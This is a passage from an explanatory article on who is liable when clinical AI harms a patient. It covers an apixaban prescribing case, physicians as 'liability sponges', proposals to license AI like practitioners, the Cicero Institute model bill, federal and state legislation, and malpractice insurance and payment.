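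The patient would then have to argue that the clinic or the company was negligent in relying on late or partial review. That is hard to prove because experts have no established practice to compare such review with. A malpractice expert can describe how a careful doctor prescribes a blood thinner, but not how many AI prescriptions a careful doctor would review each week.

**No clinician was involved.** The patient can't sue the AI because it isn't a legal person. She could sue the company that runs the service, arguing that it should have made the AI stop whenever someone on a blood thinner mentioned a new painkiller. Utah's AI office proposed such a rule, which would help her show that the precaution was feasible. If a different company built the underlying language model, she could sue that company too, though it would argue that it had supplied a general tool and had no control over its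 medical use. The pharmacist also has duties, but the pharmacy's records wouldn't show ibuprofen bought at a supermarket.

The standard for judging the AI remains largely untested. Suppose it makes five errors like this in 10,000 renewals, and physicians make ten. If a court compares the AI with a competent doctor handling this one patient, the company loses, because such a doctor would have noticed the ibuprofen. If the court asks whether the system as a whole was reasonably safe, the company can argue that it halves the number of injuries. In malpractice cases, courts usually judge the individual case, so a doctor can't excuse a careless prescription by pointing to her good average. If courts applied the same rule to AI, every patient injured by such an error would be compensated, but a company could have to pay for five injuries even though its system had prevented five others.

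### Blame without control

A company or hospital could avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping a physician in the loop to sign each output. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the physician may then become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes.

In one hypothetical case, a clinic buys software that outperforms doctors. The clinic tells its physicians to check the software's output instead of assessing patients themselves and, since checking is quicker, gives them more patients. The physicians soon approve almost everything. If a patient is harmed, the doctor's name is on the decision, although the clinic set the pace and the developer built the system. A doctor who checks 40 outputs an hour has 90 seconds for each, so an expert witness with an afternoon to study the file will easily find what she missed.

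Defenders of review can reply that the law doesn't have to blame the reviewing doctor alone. Courts can divide liability among several parties, and a doctor who has paid more than her share can often claim some of it back from the others. Hospitals can also make review more than a formality by training doctors and giving them enough time. And if no doctor signs off, the patient may have to prove a defect in software that the patient can't inspect, which is usually harder and more expensive than showing that a doctor overlooked something.

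Giorgetti and colleagues accept that courts can divide liability but think the doctor may still bear too much of it. They also doubt that explanations of the AI's output would solve the problem, because physicians can't always use them effectively. Their objection is convincing where review is too fast to work, but it doesn't justify abandoning review in general. An injured patient does need someone to sue, but that could be the company rather than the doctor. If a hospital can't give physicians time to review a task properly, it would be more honest to classify the task as autonomous and make the company or the hospital liable for the result.

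### Licensing AI like a practitioner

Several groups want to settle responsibility in advance by licensing AI much as doctors and nurses are licensed. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device regulation works poorly for generative AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas one language model can help with almost any part of medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in its summary of the proposal that one company may build a model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable for the result.

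*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, develops the idea of licensing AI that acts without review of each case. Wachter and Emanuel agree on how to regulate this AI even though they disagree about how soon AI should replace doctors' judgment.

A third version is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a template for state laws. The institute is a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

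| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the license | Ideally a new federal board | A new office in the federal health department | A state licensing agency |
| Testing | Examinations for each function the AI will perform | At least the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams | Benchmarks at least as high as the performance of a reasonably careful human clinician |
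| Early supervision | A pilot at an accredited "implementation center" | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | A provisional license, normally for two years, during which the state may require physician review |
| Scope | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy | A defined role in a particular setting | Any use for which the company has validated the model, within the limits of its license |
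| Renewal or later checks | New tests every year and reports on clinical performance | Renewal every one or two years, with continuous monitoring | Annual performance reports, with suspension if safety declines |

Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI there might be licensed to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand serious cases and those outside its scope to a human. This is a cautious start, but the clinic would still need someone to prescribe. Bergman says that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

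Most current models would probably pass the exams. The exams would also test the wrong thing if they used complete written cases, since the chatbots in the UK trial did well on such cases but badly with real users. The supervised period is therefore a more important test than the exams.

Yearly license renewal suits a doctor better than a language model, which a company may replace several times before the license expires. Attaching the license to one version of the model would be safer.

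When a doctor's license is suspended, her patients have to find another doctor, but when a regulator suspends an AI's license, every clinic that uses it loses the service on the same day. The rural clinic in Bergman's example might have nobody to take over, so a licensing scheme would need a plan for continuing care. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for closing down, but the plan mainly covers transferring patients' records and leaves open who would treat them.

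Bressman and colleagues also propose that the supervising clinician and her institution be liable when the AI has a restricted license or performs a high-risk function, and that the developer be liable when the AI has more autonomy, for example in low-risk tasks. This rule gives the woman on apixaban a clear defendant if no clinician was involved. It offers less protection to the physician with 90 seconds per case, because she would count as a supervisor however little control she had.

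### Bills in Congress and the states

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off if the state allows it and the FDA has authorized the software. Bressman and colleagues think independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch". The bill would remove one legal obstacle, but it wouldn't create the exams or supervised training they want. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

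The Cicero Institute published version 2.0 of its model bill in August 2026. A model bill has no legal force until a legislature passes it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, posted a similar text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft submitted by a member. Member drafts become official ALEC policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve them.

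The Cicero Institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, and that slow regulation harms patients who can't get care. Its bill would create a new kind of licensed provider, a company that offers clinical AI services, and would settle several questions that the apixaban case leaves open. The company would owe a professional duty, as a doctor would, to any patient who reasonably relies on the service, and would be held to the standard of a reasonable human clinician. It would have to appoint a physician as medical director, but that title alone wouldn't make the physician liable for the AI's output, which protects the director from becoming a liability sponge.

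Other parts of the bill favor the company. During the provisional period, the state would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. The woman with the bleeding ulcer is retired and has lost no wages, so pain and suffering could be a large part of her claim. Companies would also have to keep a record of each version of their software for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision. But the bill exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, and the error may have arisen there.

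The state would also find it hard to refuse a license or restrict the AI. If the state missed its deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, the company could get a temporary license by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. A new rule that significantly restricted what the AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board. Four members would be clinicians and one would represent the public, so those five couldn't pass the rule without at least one of the other four, who would be experts in fields such as technology, ethics and administration.

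The limits on early use also have a wide exception. The state could cap the number of patients during the provisional period, but the cap wouldn't apply to consenting patients who live in areas short of doctors, have several chronic illnesses or can't get a timely appointment, if a physician refers them or attests to their need. These patients have the most to gain from better access, but they include some of the sickest, for whom an untested system is most dangerous.

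Bergman and Bressman both object to leaving this to the states, though neither objects to this bill in particular. In the Penn LDI interview, Bergman says states shouldn't certify clinical competence themselves and wants a federal standard that binds every state. Bressman fears a patchwork of rules and says states should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms". The American College of Physicians' demand for independent evidence of safety in Utah would apply here too.

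A bill like this could also conflict with federal law. It treats autonomous clinical AI as a professional service that states regulate, "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". The FDA's guidance classifies software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and a state can't change that by calling the software a provider. The bill doesn't authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company with a state license might still need FDA authorization. A court would have to draw the line between practicing medicine and selling a device.

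### Insurance and payment

A license is of little use to an injured patient if the company can't pay. The Cicero bill requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. That total could be far too low for software that treats many more people than a doctor does. If an AI treated 200,000 patients a year and one in 50,000 won $1 million, the claims would come to $4 million. Under the bill, coverage should also take the number of patients into account, so a state could demand more. If the company couldn't find that much coverage at a price it could afford, it couldn't get a license.

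Payment is less of an obstacle for cheap services. Nolla's acne patients, for example, can pay the small monthly fee themselves. Care that includes tests, follow-up and on-call physicians costs much more, and many patients could use it only if their insurance paid.

The Cicero bill would bar insurers from refusing to cover a medically necessary service just because a licensed AI provided it, if they would cover the same service from a human. This wouldn't reach every patient, because federal law prevents states from regulating many employers' health plans. The state would also have to fund AI care under Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, entirely by itself until the federal government agreed to share the cost. The patients with the fewest doctors may therefore have to wait for a federal decision on payment, even in a state that has licensed the AI.
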